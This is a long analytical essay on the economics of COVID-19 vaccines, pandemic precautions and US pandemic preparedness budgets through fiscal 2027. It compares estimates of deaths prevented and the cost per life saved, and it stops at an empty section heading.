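A month's delay in getting a vaccine can do far more harm than building a factory that goes unused. In early 2021, COVID-19 was killing about 300,000 people a month worldwide and reducing global output by about $500 billion a month, according to slides for *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021). The slides also cite a broader estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States alone about $800 billion a month. That estimate comes from the economists who put the total US cost at $16 trillion.

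At $800 billion a month, the pandemic cost about $27 billion a day. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion to build before the trial results are in, and the vaccine has only a 20% chance of working. On average, building early would pay for itself if a successful vaccine ended the pandemic about five hours sooner. This calculation overstates the benefit, because vaccination reduces the harm gradually and another vaccine might be ready anyway. But if the benefit were only 1% as large, building early would still pay for itself by making a successful vaccine available 19 days sooner, and waiting for trial results takes months.

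The same reasoning supports paying for several vaccines. If each of six vaccines has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 74%. If vaccines of the same type always succeed or fail together, that chance falls to 49% for six vaccines spread across three types, and to 20% if all six are of one type. Warp Speed's choice of different types mattered because it reduced the risk that all its vaccines would fail together.

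Even the sixth vaccine, which adds the least to the chance of success, seems worth funding. If the vaccines' chances are independent, it raises the probability of at least one success from 67% to 74%. If a success would end the pandemic just one month sooner, that increase is worth about $50 billion, far more than the government committed to any of the six in 2020.

Advance orders aren't always worth it. *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* describes how buyers used them early in 2020 to secure masks and other protective equipment. So many new firms entered the market that prices soon fell back to normal, and some buyers had paid extra to get equipment only slightly sooner. Advance orders made more sense for vaccines, because few companies could make them and none could do so quickly without a specialized factory.

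### What the US spent at each stage

The most careful breakdown covers only the two mRNA vaccines, which about 92% of fully vaccinated Americans received. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) identified 205 researchers behind the key inventions, traced their federal grants, and added contracts from BARDA and the Defense Department.

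| Stage | Period | Spending ($ millions, 2022 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 1985–2019 | 337 |
| Clinical trials | January 2020–March 2022 | 2,258 |
| Manufacturing and basic research | January 2020–March 2022 | 108 |
| Vaccine purchases | January 2020–March 2022 | 29,210 |
| Total | | 31,912 |

The purchases covered 2 billion doses, including 1 billion that the US bought from Pfizer-BioNTech at a much lower price to donate abroad. The government committed most of this money after it knew that the vaccines worked. The two orders it placed in summer 2020, before it knew this, cost about $3.5 billion, or roughly an eighth of the purchase total.

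Research before the pandemic received about 1% of the total, or less than $10 million a year over 35 years. Little of it was preparation for a coronavirus. BARDA's $148 million paid for a Moderna vaccine against Zika, and the Defense Department's $72 million was part of an effort to protect soldiers from infectious diseases.

The $337 million understates the cost of being ready because it covers only the research that led directly to the successful vaccines, and nobody allocating money in 2005 could have known which research would matter in 2020. Lalani and colleagues found another $5.9 billion in indirectly related grants. They also cite a study with broader search terms, which found that the National Institutes of Health spent $17.2 billion on vaccine technologies before 2020, including $943 million on mRNA.

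### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Every estimate of how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented compares the real pandemic with a hypothetical one without vaccines. The published estimates differ by a factor of eight worldwide, and by more than that for the United States.

The best-known global estimate of the deaths prevented by COVID-19 vaccines comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted a model of viral spread to deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China, to infer how easily the virus was spreading at each point, given people's behavior at the time. They then ran the model again with the same behavior but no vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021 based on officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million based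 on excess deaths, which include those that countries failed to record.

The main US estimates come from a model by researchers at Yale, York University and the Commonwealth Fund, a health care foundation. It simulates individuals catching the virus, getting vaccinated and gradually losing their immunity. The researchers fitted it to reported US cases, then ran it without vaccines. In December 2021 they estimated that vaccines had prevented 1.1 million deaths by the end of November, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study estimates COVID-19 vaccines averted 10.3 million hospitalizations* (2021). Watson and colleagues say their US estimate based on reported deaths was similar.

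The total rose quickly after that. Sah, Vilches and colleagues (2022) extended the model to March 2022 in *Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden* and estimated that vaccination had prevented 2.27 million deaths. CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved US $1.15 trillion, 3 million lives* put the figure at 3.2 million by November 2022.

The later figures look too high. Nearly a million Americans had died of COVID-19 by March 2022, so another 2.27 million deaths would have brought the toll to about 1% of the population. Most estimates of the chance of dying from a first infection, before vaccines, were below 1% for the US as a whole. To reach that toll, almost everybody would therefore have had to catch the virus, and many people more than once, without anyone becoming more careful as deaths rose. The figure of 1.1 million has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

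Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to predict how people and governments would have reacted without vaccines. They found the largest effects in countries that vaccinated widely and then relaxed their restrictions. Without vaccines, some of those countries would have kept the restrictions, so some of the benefit that the model counts as lives saved was actually greater freedom.

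Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues give a much lower global estimate of 2.5 million deaths prevented between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. That is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses, and about 90% of the people saved were 60 or older, HealthDay (2025) reports. Watson and colleagues' estimate based on excess deaths works out to one death prevented for every 280 doses.

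Ioannidis and colleagues worked from assumptions about how deadly an infection was and how well the vaccines protected people, rather than fitting a model of transmission to each country's deaths. A small part of the gap arises because models of transmission also count people who were never exposed because others had been vaccinated. But 79% of the deaths prevented in Watson and colleagues' model, or 15.5 million, were among people whom the vaccine protected directly. Assumptions about effectiveness could explain an eightfold difference only if one team thought the vaccines hardly worked, and neither did. Most of the gap must therefore come from differing estimates of how many unvaccinated people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died.

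The 19.8 million figure implies that about 1 in 200 people in the countries studied would have died in a single year without vaccines. This would be possible only if nearly everyone had carried on as before. But the 2.5 million figure looks too low. The virus directly killed perhaps 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, most of them unvaccinated, even with lockdowns. It would be surprising if vaccinating more than half the world had saved less than a quarter as many people over four years.

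UnHerd (2025) objects that all these models assume vaccines save lives, so they can only estimate how many. This is true of the arithmetic, but the assumption is based on trials and on comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The objection is more useful as a warning that the totals are estimates, not measurements.

### What each prevented death cost

The US total depends on which costs are counted. The $32 billion in the breakdown leaves out the other vaccines and the cost of administering doses. Americans had received about 560 million doses by March 2022. At $40 a dose, the rate Medicare paid providers for most of 2021, administering them cost about $22 billion. Adding that to BARDA's $40 billion gives $62 billion.

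We can compare both costs with four estimates of deaths prevented. Two come from the Commonwealth Fund's model. The third, cited in *Evaluating the cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 mRNA primary-series vaccination in Qatar*, is 235,000 US deaths prevented in the first year. It is much lower than 1.1 million largely because it covers only vaccinated people. The fourth applies Ioannidis and colleagues' global rate of one death prevented per 5,400 doses to the 560 million US doses. It is probably too low, because the US has an older population than most countries and vaccinated many people before they had been infected.

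| Estimate | US deaths prevented | Cost per death at $32 billion | Cost per death at $62 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues, to March 2022 | 2.27 million | $14,000 | $27,000 |
| Commonwealth Fund, to November 2021 | 1.1 million | $29,000 | $56,000 |
| Vaccinated people only, first year | 235,000 | $136,000 | $264,000 |
| Ioannidis's global rate per dose | 104,000 | $310,000 | $600,000 |

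The table leaves out the estimate of 3.2 million because neither cost includes the vaccine the government bought after March 2022. In the other rows, the periods don't match exactly. Both costs also include doses for other countries, which makes the cost per American life saved look higher than it was.

None of this changes the result much. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, $62 billion in spending breaks even if it prevents 6,200 deaths. The most pessimistic row shows about 17 times that many.

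The cost was low even per year of life saved, which matters if the vaccines mostly saved old people, who had fewer years left to live. Sah and colleagues estimate that vaccination saved 16.6 million years of life, or about seven years for each death prevented. At $62 billion, that is about $3,700 per year of life, which is very cheap by the standards of American medicine. They also estimate that vaccination avoided $895 billion in direct health care costs. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the savings were larger than the $62 billion spent, so the program paid for itself without counting the value of the lives saved.

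The global figures are similar. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing, making and delivering the vaccines worldwide cost $79.4 billion through 2021. If vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths, that is about $4,000 per death prevented. The true cost was probably higher, because they assume a delivery cost of $3.70 per vaccinated person everywhere, a figure from studies of poorer countries.

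They calculate that each dollar returned $809 if the value of a statistical life rises with national income, and about $60 if health gains are valued at what it would have cost each country's health system to achieve them in other ways. Both figures depend on Watson and colleagues' estimate of deaths prevented. If vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths instead, the $809 would fall to about $100.

### What officials could have expected in 2020

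These costs per death are based on what actually happened, but nobody who signed a contract in August 2020 knew that two of the vaccines would work so well and so soon. To infer what the government was willing to pay, we have to use what officials could have believed at the time.

COVID-19 was then killing roughly 1,000 Americans a day, or 30,000 a month. A cautious official might have expected a vaccine to prevent only about one month's deaths, because the epidemic could fade or a vaccine could arrive nearly as soon without federal help. A more worried official might have expected it to prevent a million deaths. The chance of success was just as uncertain. The table shows the $11 billion committed by the end of August divided by the expected number of deaths prevented.

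| Chance that the program succeeds | 30,000 deaths prevented if it does | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.7 million | $1.1 million | $110,000 |
| 50% | $730,000 | $220,000 | $22,000 |
| 75% | $490,000 | $150,000 | $15,000 |

All of these figures are below $10 million, so Warp Speed was a good decision even on pessimistic assumptions. The real figures were somewhat lower, because the government would have owed Pfizer nothing if its vaccine had failed.

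Each number in the table is also a lower bound on what an official with those beliefs was willing to pay to prevent a death. For example, with a 50% chance of preventing 100,000 deaths, the bound is $220,000. This bound is very weak, and it is weaker still because the spending was surely also meant to reopen schools and businesses, given how much output the country was losing.

As with BioShield's smallpox vaccine, the purchase implies a higher minimum for a pessimist (up to $3.7 million here) than for an optimist. We don't know what each official believed, so $15,000 is about the only minimum in the table that we can be fairly sure of.

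### Why a low price doesn't show the most a government would pay

The prices governments paid for COVID-19 vaccines are a poor measure of how much they valued the lives at stake, because those prices depended on what the companies asked for and how hard the governments bargained. Similarly, a person who buys a life-saving drug for $20 might have been willing to pay $20,000 for it.

Later purchases give a slightly better idea of what the US was willing to pay. It paid Pfizer $24 a dose in 2021 and $30.48 for a new booster in 2022, according to Lalani and colleagues, so $19.50 wasn't its limit. If one dose in 5,400 prevents a death, a price of $30.48 comes to about $165,000 per death prevented, before the cost of giving the shots. The boosters may have cost more per death prevented, since most people already had some immunity by 2022. Even this figure is only a minimum. By spring 2022, Congress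 was arguing over a bill with less than $4.25 billion for further vaccination.

To find a maximum for the value governments placed on preventing deaths, we need something they refused to buy. The best candidate is extra vaccine factory capacity. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, argue that more capacity means faster vaccination in a pandemic. Vaccinating 5 billion people would take 20 months if the world could make 3 billion courses a year (a course is the one or two doses a person needs), and 15 months if it could make 4 billion.

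They estimated that capacity for 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, including $8.7 trillion in economic output alone. That is about $5,800 per course. Each further billion was worth about half as much as the one before. According to a passage quoted in the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *Why States should invest in vaccine capacity*, capacity for another billion courses a year in early 2021 would have completed widespread vaccination more than four months sooner, a benefit of $576 to $989 per course. Governments were paying $6 to $40 per course at the time.

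A company has little reason to build that capacity without extra payment. If it gets $40 per course whether it delivers in March or September, a second factory mostly lets it make the same sales earlier. Governments would have had to pay for speed separately, either by covering the cost of factories or by offering more for early delivery.

Alex Tabarrok, one of the economists on the paper, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that governments had put trillions of dollars into supporting their economies but only around $20 billion into vaccines, which he called "far too little". The team had been advising governments to invest more, so it had a stake in this conclusion, and the trillions depend on rough estimates of what the pandemic was costing. But the gap between $40 and $576 leaves a lot of room for error. Governments could also have seen this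 gap at the time, since the team's *Supplementary Materials for Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021) starts from a forecast of lost output that the International Monetary Fund published in April 2020, before Warp Speed began.

This might supply the missing maximum. Suppose the extra billion courses cost $40 billion, and finishing four months sooner prevented a quarter of the 300,000 deaths in each of those months. That would prevent 300,000 deaths in total, at about $133,000 each. If governments refused this deal, they seem to have valued a life at less than $133,000.

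But the deal was worth taking even for a government that put no value on lives. If half of the $576 per course was economic output, as in the estimate for the first 3 billion, the extra capacity would have returned at least $288 billion in output for $40 billion. So a low value on life can't be why governments passed it up. A more likely reason is that rich countries had already reserved enough doses for themselves, and most of the gain from finishing sooner would have gone to other countries. Another is that factories needed scarce equipment and trained staff, so some of the capacity may not have been for sale at $40 a course, or at any price, in time to help.

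## Economic output lost to COVID-19 precautions

Before vaccines arrived, Americans protected themselves from COVID-19 mainly by staying apart. They stopped eating out, traveling and going to the office, and the economy shrank. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) writes that the United States effectively "spent" about 4% of GDP, in the form of this lost output, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones uses the comparison to introduce a model of spending on AI risk.

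US GDP was about $21.4 trillion in 2019, so a 4% loss is about $860 billion, or $2,600 per person. That is roughly 380 times what Congress provided for the stockpile, BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza in fiscal 2020. A 0.3% risk of death for 330 million people is about 1 million deaths, so the loss comes to about $870,000 per death.

The 4% is plausible, because GDP fell by about 2% in 2020, when forecasters had expected it to grow by about 2%. But some of that loss had other causes, such as falling exports, and GDP misses some of what people gave up. *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19* (Fernández-Villaverde and Jones, 2020) points out that statisticians measure government services mostly by what they cost. A closed school whose teachers still get paid therefore adds almost as much to GDP as an open one.

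Countries that lost similar shares of output could have very different death rates. By October 2020, Sweden and Norway had each lost about 2% of a year's GDP, but Sweden had about 575 COVID-19 deaths per million people and Norway had 50. The United Kingdom had lost 6% and had more than 600 deaths per million. Luck explains some of these differences, but Fernández-Villaverde and Jones also suspect that better policies, such as widespread testing and masks, helped some countries limit both deaths and economic losses.

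### How much of the loss governments ordered

Jones's paper describes the 4% loss as the result of individuals limiting their own activity, and the evidence supports this explanation. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, instead attributes the loss to lockdowns and other public health measures, in which case it would mostly reflect government decisions.

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone location data to count customer visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March and mid-May 2020. Visits fell by 60%. Officials issued stay-at-home orders when the virus was spreading, and the spread also frightened customers. A simple comparison, which suggests that the orders cut visits roughly in half, therefore attributes to the orders some of the decline caused by fear.

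"Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion" separates the effect of legal orders from that of people choosing to stay home by comparing businesses in the same commuting zone but under different rules. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had stay-at-home orders, while neighboring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa did not. In other zones, one side's order started earlier. Customers on both sides faced much the same outbreak, so any extra fall in visits on the side with an order was probably due to the order. Legal orders explained only 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in consumer visits.

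Other patterns point to fear. Visits began falling before most orders took effect. They fell by over 70% at the busiest fifth of businesses but by about 45% at the quietest fifth. Visits dropped by about 8% when an order began and recovered by only about 5% when it ended.

The study covers shops, restaurants and other consumer businesses, but not factories, and it counts visits rather than dollars. The border comparison could also understate the orders' effect, because it misses any drop in visits that an order caused on both sides of the border. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* notes that households may take a lockdown as a sign of how severe an outbreak is, so the order in Illinois could also have frightened people in Iowa into making fewer visits.

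*Epidemiological and Economic Effects of Lockdown* (Arnon, Ricco and Smetters, 2020) reached a similar result with a model that combines the spread of the disease with people's reactions to it. It attributes 7% of the fall in contacts between people, and 15% of the fall in employment, to government mandates. Goolsbee and Syverson cite one study that attributes 60% of the fall in employment to state policies, but object that it couldn't rule out that employment started falling before the policies began.

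If orders caused 12% to 15% of the $860 billion in lost output, they account for about $100 billion to $130 billion. The rest came from private behavior that no legislature voted for.

The orders give a rough idea of what governments were willing to sacrifice. Arnon and colleagues estimate that mandates prevented more than 33,000 deaths by the end of May 2020 and eliminated almost 3 million jobs. If each job disappeared for three months and would have produced $100,000 of output a year, the mandates cost about $75 billion, or $2.3 million per death prevented. A governor who expected that result and issued an order must have valued a life at $2.3 million or more, a much higher minimum than the vaccine purchases imply. The governors of the eight states that never issued a general order may have valued lives less, or they may have thought that people were already being careful enough.

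### Deaths that happened and deaths prevented

The main flaw in Jones's comparison is its use of 0.3%, which is roughly the share of Americans who died of COVID-19 despite the precautions. The benefit of the precautions was the deaths they prevented. If precautions with the same $860 billion cost had kept American deaths to 100,000, Jones's method would give $8.6 million per death, making the precautions look ten times as expensive because they had saved more people.

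*The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024) estimates how many US deaths precautions prevented, using a model that matches recorded deaths and blood tests for past infection. Fewer than 20% of Americans had caught the virus by January 2021, but in the model almost everyone would have caught it by late summer 2020 if nobody had taken precautions. Vaccines would have arrived too late, and the virus killed about 1% of people infected in early 2020, twice the rate for unvaccinated people in 2021. The model gives 3.35 million deaths by February 2024 without precautions and 1.18 million with them, a difference of 2.17 million.

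Atkeson and Kissler call this an overstatement, because deaths would have peaked at over 60,000 a day and people would surely have reacted without being told to. That is a good reason not to credit government policy with saving 2.17 million lives, but it is a weaker objection here because the $860 billion includes the cost of people reacting on their own. The model also has to describe a country unlike any that existed, which is a bigger problem. Coady Wing, commenting on the paper, notes that most of the model's values were chosen because they were plausible, not estimated, and that a different model might fit the same data but give a different answer.

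Their preferred estimate is that precautions and vaccines together prevented about 800,000 deaths, compared with a pandemic in which people took the same precautions but no vaccine ever came. About 68% of Americans got vaccinated before their first infection, and most of them could do so only because precautions had slowed the virus. We can use 800,000 as a low estimate for precautions, since it includes the benefit of waiting for a vaccine but not the benefit of catching the virus later, when it was less deadly. Other estimates credit vaccines with saving largely the same lives, so the two totals can't be added.

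An even lower figure comes from Thomas Philippon, another commenter, who cites an estimate that working and shopping remotely saved about 200,000 lives.

| What the estimate covers | Deaths prevented | Output lost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work and shopping only | 200,000 | $4.3 million |
| Time gained for vaccines | 800,000 | $1.1 million |
| All precautions, compared with none | 2.17 million | $400,000 |

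The estimate in the first row is too high because it divides the cost of all precautions by the benefit of only some of them. The other two rows give $400,000 to $1.1 million. Jones's ratio of $870,000 falls within that range only because the number of Americans who died happens to be close to the number saved by precautions. The true cost may be lower still, because an epidemic that infected almost everyone within a few months would also have damaged the economy.

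Even a correct cost per death prevented wouldn't show what people were willing to pay. Someone who skips a $50 restaurant meal gives up an evening out but keeps the $50. The restaurant and its staff, who didn't make the decision, lose the income. The customer may also be less careful than would be best for everyone. Syverson told Chicago Booth that people take precautions only until the inconvenience equals the benefit to themselves, without fully counting the people they might infect.

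A survey experiment in early 2021, which Wing cites, measured willingness to pay more directly. The median person would pay about $50 for a COVID-19 vaccination, while the usual values of a statistical life imply about $2,700. Taken literally, $50 implies a value of less than $200,000 per life. But some people disliked needles or doubted that the vaccine was safe, so the $50 probably reflects their attitudes to vaccination as much as the value they place on life.

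### Whether relief payments belong in the sum

The federal government spent about $5 trillion on relief, according to Philippon, almost six times the $860 billion in lost output. Most of that spending shouldn't be added to the lost output, because it was transfers. When a laid-off waiter gets a check, the waiter gains what taxpayers eventually lose. The real loss is the meals that nobody cooked or served, and the $860 billion already includes it, so adding the check would count it twice.

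Relief does have some real costs, because running the programs takes work and the taxes that eventually pay for them discourage other activity. But only relief that helped people take precautions should count. Philippon thinks the social insurance and public health spending let households cut back on in-person work, and that the rest was arguably unnecessary. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the extra cost of all $5 trillion of relief is $1.25 trillion, which is more than the lost output. If a fifth of the relief helped people stay home, the extra cost of that fifth was about $250 billion, which would raise the cost per death prevented by about 30%.

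### What avoiding the deaths would have been worth

In *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) estimated how much of one year's consumption people should be willing to give up to avoid all the pandemic's deaths. As a first approximation, they multiplied the share of people who would die by the years of life each victim would lose and by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

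The last number is based on the Environmental Protection Agency's VSL, which was $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. A 40-year-old had about 40 years of life left, so each year was worth about $185,000, or six times the average American's annual consumption. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, who had an average of about 14.5 years left. At 2020 levels of consumption, adjusting for their shorter remaining lifespan reduces the value of preventing a death from $10.8 million to about $3.9 million.

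With a mortality rate of 0.44%, which they based on antibody tests in Indiana, the formula gives 0.0044 × 14.5 × 6, or 38% of a year's consumption. They then accounted for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last. Under their assumptions, this turns a share *a* into *a*/(1 + *a*), so 38% becomes 28%. The table shows the effect of each step and the results for a higher mortality rate of 0.81%, from an early forecast by Imperial College London. The first row leaves out both adjustments and uses the 40 years that an average American has left to live.

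| Assumption | 0.44% mortality | 0.81% mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Each victim loses 40 years | 106% | 194% |
| Each victim loses 14.5 years | 38% | 70% |
| 14.5 years, and larger cuts hurt more | 28% | 41% |

Jones's 2025 paper describes the 28% as a share of GDP, but in the original calculation it is a share of consumption, which was about $14.7 trillion a year at the end of 2019. So 28% is about $4.1 trillion, or 19% of GDP.

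The adjustment for age is reasonable but disputed. Thunström and colleagues, whom Hall and colleagues cite, valued each of the 1.24 million lives they expected social distancing to save at the full $10 million, for a total of $12.4 trillion. Age also matters less than one might expect when the median victim was about 75. People under 65 had more years to lose, so they account for 23 of the 41 percentage points in the high-mortality case.

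The 28% assumes a VSL from other decisions, so it isn't evidence of what Americans were willing to pay during the pandemic. But we can use the same values to judge the precautions. At $3.9 million per death prevented, they would have had to prevent about 220,000 deaths to justify $860 billion in lost output. The estimates of 800,000 and 2.17 million are both far higher, so the precautions as a whole were probably worth the lost output. This is less certain if lost schooling and isolation are also counted.

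Jones is cautious about the comparison in the body of the 2025 paper, writing that there is "little sense" that the 4% was optimal, but concludes that spending it "made sense". Both statements can be true, because precautions can be worth their total cost even if some were wasteful. Arnon and colleagues, for example, estimate that earlier stay-at-home orders and school closures, without orders for businesses to close, could have saved more lives and a million jobs.

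Jones also concedes that the pandemic was relatively short. People who give up 4% of a year's income in an emergency haven't shown that they would give it up every year for a decade. If a pandemic like COVID-19 has a 2% chance of starting each year, losing 4% of a year's GDP in each one averages 0.08% of GDP a year, or about $17 billion.

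## US preparedness budgets since 2021

Eighteen months into the pandemic, the White House asked for a large and lasting increase in preparedness spending, but Congress provided very little of it. The yearly budgets for the stockpile and for developing vaccines and drugs have grown only about 10% since 2020, after inflation.

### The 2021 plan

The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, on top of existing budgets. Its main aim was to make vaccines faster. Developers took 314 days to design and test the first COVID-19 vaccine, which was a record. The plan's goal was to do this in 100 days for any virus that infects people, and to have enough vaccine for every American within 130 days and for the world within 200.

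Vaccines, drugs and tests made up $41 billion of the total. Another $6.5 billion was for public health departments and laboratories, $5.4 billion for early warning and monitoring, and $3.1 billion for better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.

The plan emphasized vaccines because scientists had been lucky with COVID-19. They could design a vaccine within days because they had studied coronaviruses for nearly 20 years. At least 25 other families of viruses infect people, and scientists know much less about most of them. Under the plan, scientists would closely study one or more representative viruses from each family and test prototype vaccines in advance.

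The other problem was making enough vaccine doses. At the time, Pfizer-BioNTech's five plants would have needed about three years to produce 20 billion doses, or under four months if researchers could make a tenth of the dose work. The White House thought it impractical to keep idle factories ready for a pandemic, so it wanted factories that normally make other products and can switch quickly to vaccines.

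The plan's economic argument was that a $16 trillion pandemic every 20 years costs the country an average of $800 billion a year. The plan would have prevented only part of that loss. One such pandemic every 20 years also implies a 5% annual chance, higher than the simulations suggest. With a 2% chance, the average loss is $320 billion a year. The plan would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, so it would have needed to prevent 2% to 3% of that $320 billion to break even.

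### What Congress did with the proposals

The administration first tried to get the money through the Build Back Better bill, a large package of social and climate spending. The White House proposed $30 billion for preparedness, then lowered this to a first installment of $15 billion, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. The version then moving through Congress included $10 billion.

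KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* gives a lower figure for the same bill, reporting that the House cut preparedness funding from $15.8 billion to $3 billion. The two sources probably differ because KFF counts $7 billion for the CDC and health departments as public health infrastructure rather than preparedness. The bill stalled in the Senate, and the law that replaced it in 2022 left out the preparedness money.

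In March 2022 the president asked for more. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) describes a request for $88.2 billion over five years:

| Recipient | Request ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| ASPR, mostly for developing and manufacturing countermeasures | 40.0 |
| CDC | 28.0 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 12.1 |
| State Department and USAID | 6.5 |
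| Food and Drug Administration | 1.6 |

This would have been mandatory funding, meaning one law would have provided the money for all five years. Agencies and vaccine companies would not have had to depend on a vote every year. Avoiding annual votes was also the original idea behind BioShield.

Congress responded that December with the PREVENT Pandemics Act, the first set of cross-cutting reforms to preparedness policy since COVID-19 began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (2023). The act set up a White House office to coordinate pandemic work and strengthened the collection of health data, but it provided no major new funding. Congress also refused a separate $10 billion request for the COVID-19 response. Republicans argued that earlier bills had already provided billions, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic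 prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022).

Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, welcomed the act but worried that Congress would think it had finished the job. Zeke Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania said the act prepared the country "to have a really bad response" next time. A Democratic bill to give public health $4.5 billion a year had no Republican cosponsors.

The next increases were small. For fiscal 2024, Congress planned to give BARDA $65 million more and the stockpile $15 million more, in a package that also took back $4.3 billion of unspent COVID-19 money (Axios (2024)).

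### Annual budgets compared with 2020

The four budget lines that Congress funded at $2.26 billion just before COVID-19 totaled $3.21 billion in fiscal 2026. The 2026 amounts come from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The last column is based on an assumed 28% rise in prices over the six years, which is roughly how much consumer prices rose.

| Program | Fiscal 2020 ($ millions) | Fiscal 2026 ($ millions) | Change | Change after inflation |
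|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA development | 562 | 1,050 | +87% | +46% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 705 | 1,000 | +42% | +11% |
| Project BioShield | 735 | 850 | +16% | −10% |
| Pandemic influenza | 260 | 308 | +18% | −7% |
| Total | 2,262 | 3,208 | +42% | +11% |

If prices instead rose by 25%, the total grew by 13% after inflation, and if they rose by 30%, it grew by 9%. The 11% increase is about $310 million a year in 2026 prices. The 2021 plan called for at least $6.5 billion a year in new money, although it also covered agencies and programs outside these four budget lines.

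The influenza budget line, the only one solely for natural pandemics, is now slightly smaller, after inflation, than before COVID-19. H5N1 bird flu reached more than 1,000 American dairy herds by September 2025, and 71 people caught it, two of whom died. The influenza program has been of some use in this outbreak because BARDA, unlike in 2009, could order millions of vaccine doses made from a well-matched strain. Nobody has needed them, since the virus hasn't spread from person to person.

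Congress protected these programs from cuts. For fiscal 2026, the president requested about $2.53 billion for the four lines, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), and Congress provided 27% more. It also rejected his proposal to cut $33 billion from the health department as a whole (CT Mirror).

### The budget for fiscal 2027

For 2027 the president again proposed cuts. BARDA's development budget would fall from $1,050 million to $654 million, though about $105 million of the difference would move to a new line for staff and administration. BioShield would get $725 million and the stockpile $938 million, while influenza funding would stay the same. The stockpile's reduction may also be partly staff costs. Even with that whole reduction and the $105 million added back, the four lines would total $2.8 billion, slightly less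 than in 2020 after adjusting for inflation.

The request would also end the $240 million hospital preparedness grant program. The largest increase, $317 million, appears to be mainly for making essential medicines and their ingredients in the United States. This could help if a pandemic disrupted trade, but it would also help with ordinary drug shortages, so only part of it is pandemic spending.

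The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the bill 34 to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would cut ASPR by only $44 million and increase funding for BioShield and the stockpile, but it would cut hospital preparedness by $237 million (R&D World). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends $209.9 billion in base discretionary funding for all the departments in the bill. These are committee proposals, and last year's experience suggests that the president's request is a poor guide to what Congress will enact.

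### What the agencies say they need

The law requires ASPR to prepare a five-year estimate of the cost of developing and stockpiling the medical countermeasures the country needs. The agencies base it on their professional judgment, without weighing competing priorities. In July 2026, ASPR estimated the need at $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029.

The five-year estimate uses the $6.7 billion enacted for 2025 and the $6.7 billion requested for 2026. The other $53.5 billion is for 2027 to 2029. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* explains that the agencies will get only $20 billion for those three years if funding stays flat, which leaves a gap of $33.5 billion. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the gap because its estimated need rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027.

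The flat-funding figure has two problems that almost cancel out. First, it uses the president's 2026 request for BARDA and the stockpile, which was about $675 million lower than what Congress enacted. Using the enacted amount reduces the gap by $2 billion over three years. Second, the 2026 figure for NIH includes $1.7 billion for pandemic research that an appendix describes as a professional judgment, so perhaps nobody has requested it. If NIH instead continued to spend what it did in 2025, the gap would grow by $1.9 billion.

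A bigger reason for caution is that the estimates of need change a lot. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2024) put the five-year need at $79.5 billion, $15.5 billion more than the previous estimate, and the fiscal 2025 need at $20.5 billion, about three times what Congress gave the agencies. The agencies that write these estimates would receive the money, and they don't estimate how many deaths it would prevent. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the latest version has no cohesive plan, and that scattered responsibility keeps the government from setting clear priorities if Congress provides less.

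The agencies' case is strongest for the part of the increase that would only preserve existing protection, by replacing products they already have. BARDA had supported 110 products or uses cleared by regulators by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024. After BioShield makes the first purchases of a new drug, the stockpile is supposed to take over and replace doses as they expire. ASPR expects this to cost $2.8 billion over the five years. If the stockpile can't afford it, companies with no other customers may stop production, and the government would lose a product it paid to develop.

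### The canceled mRNA projects

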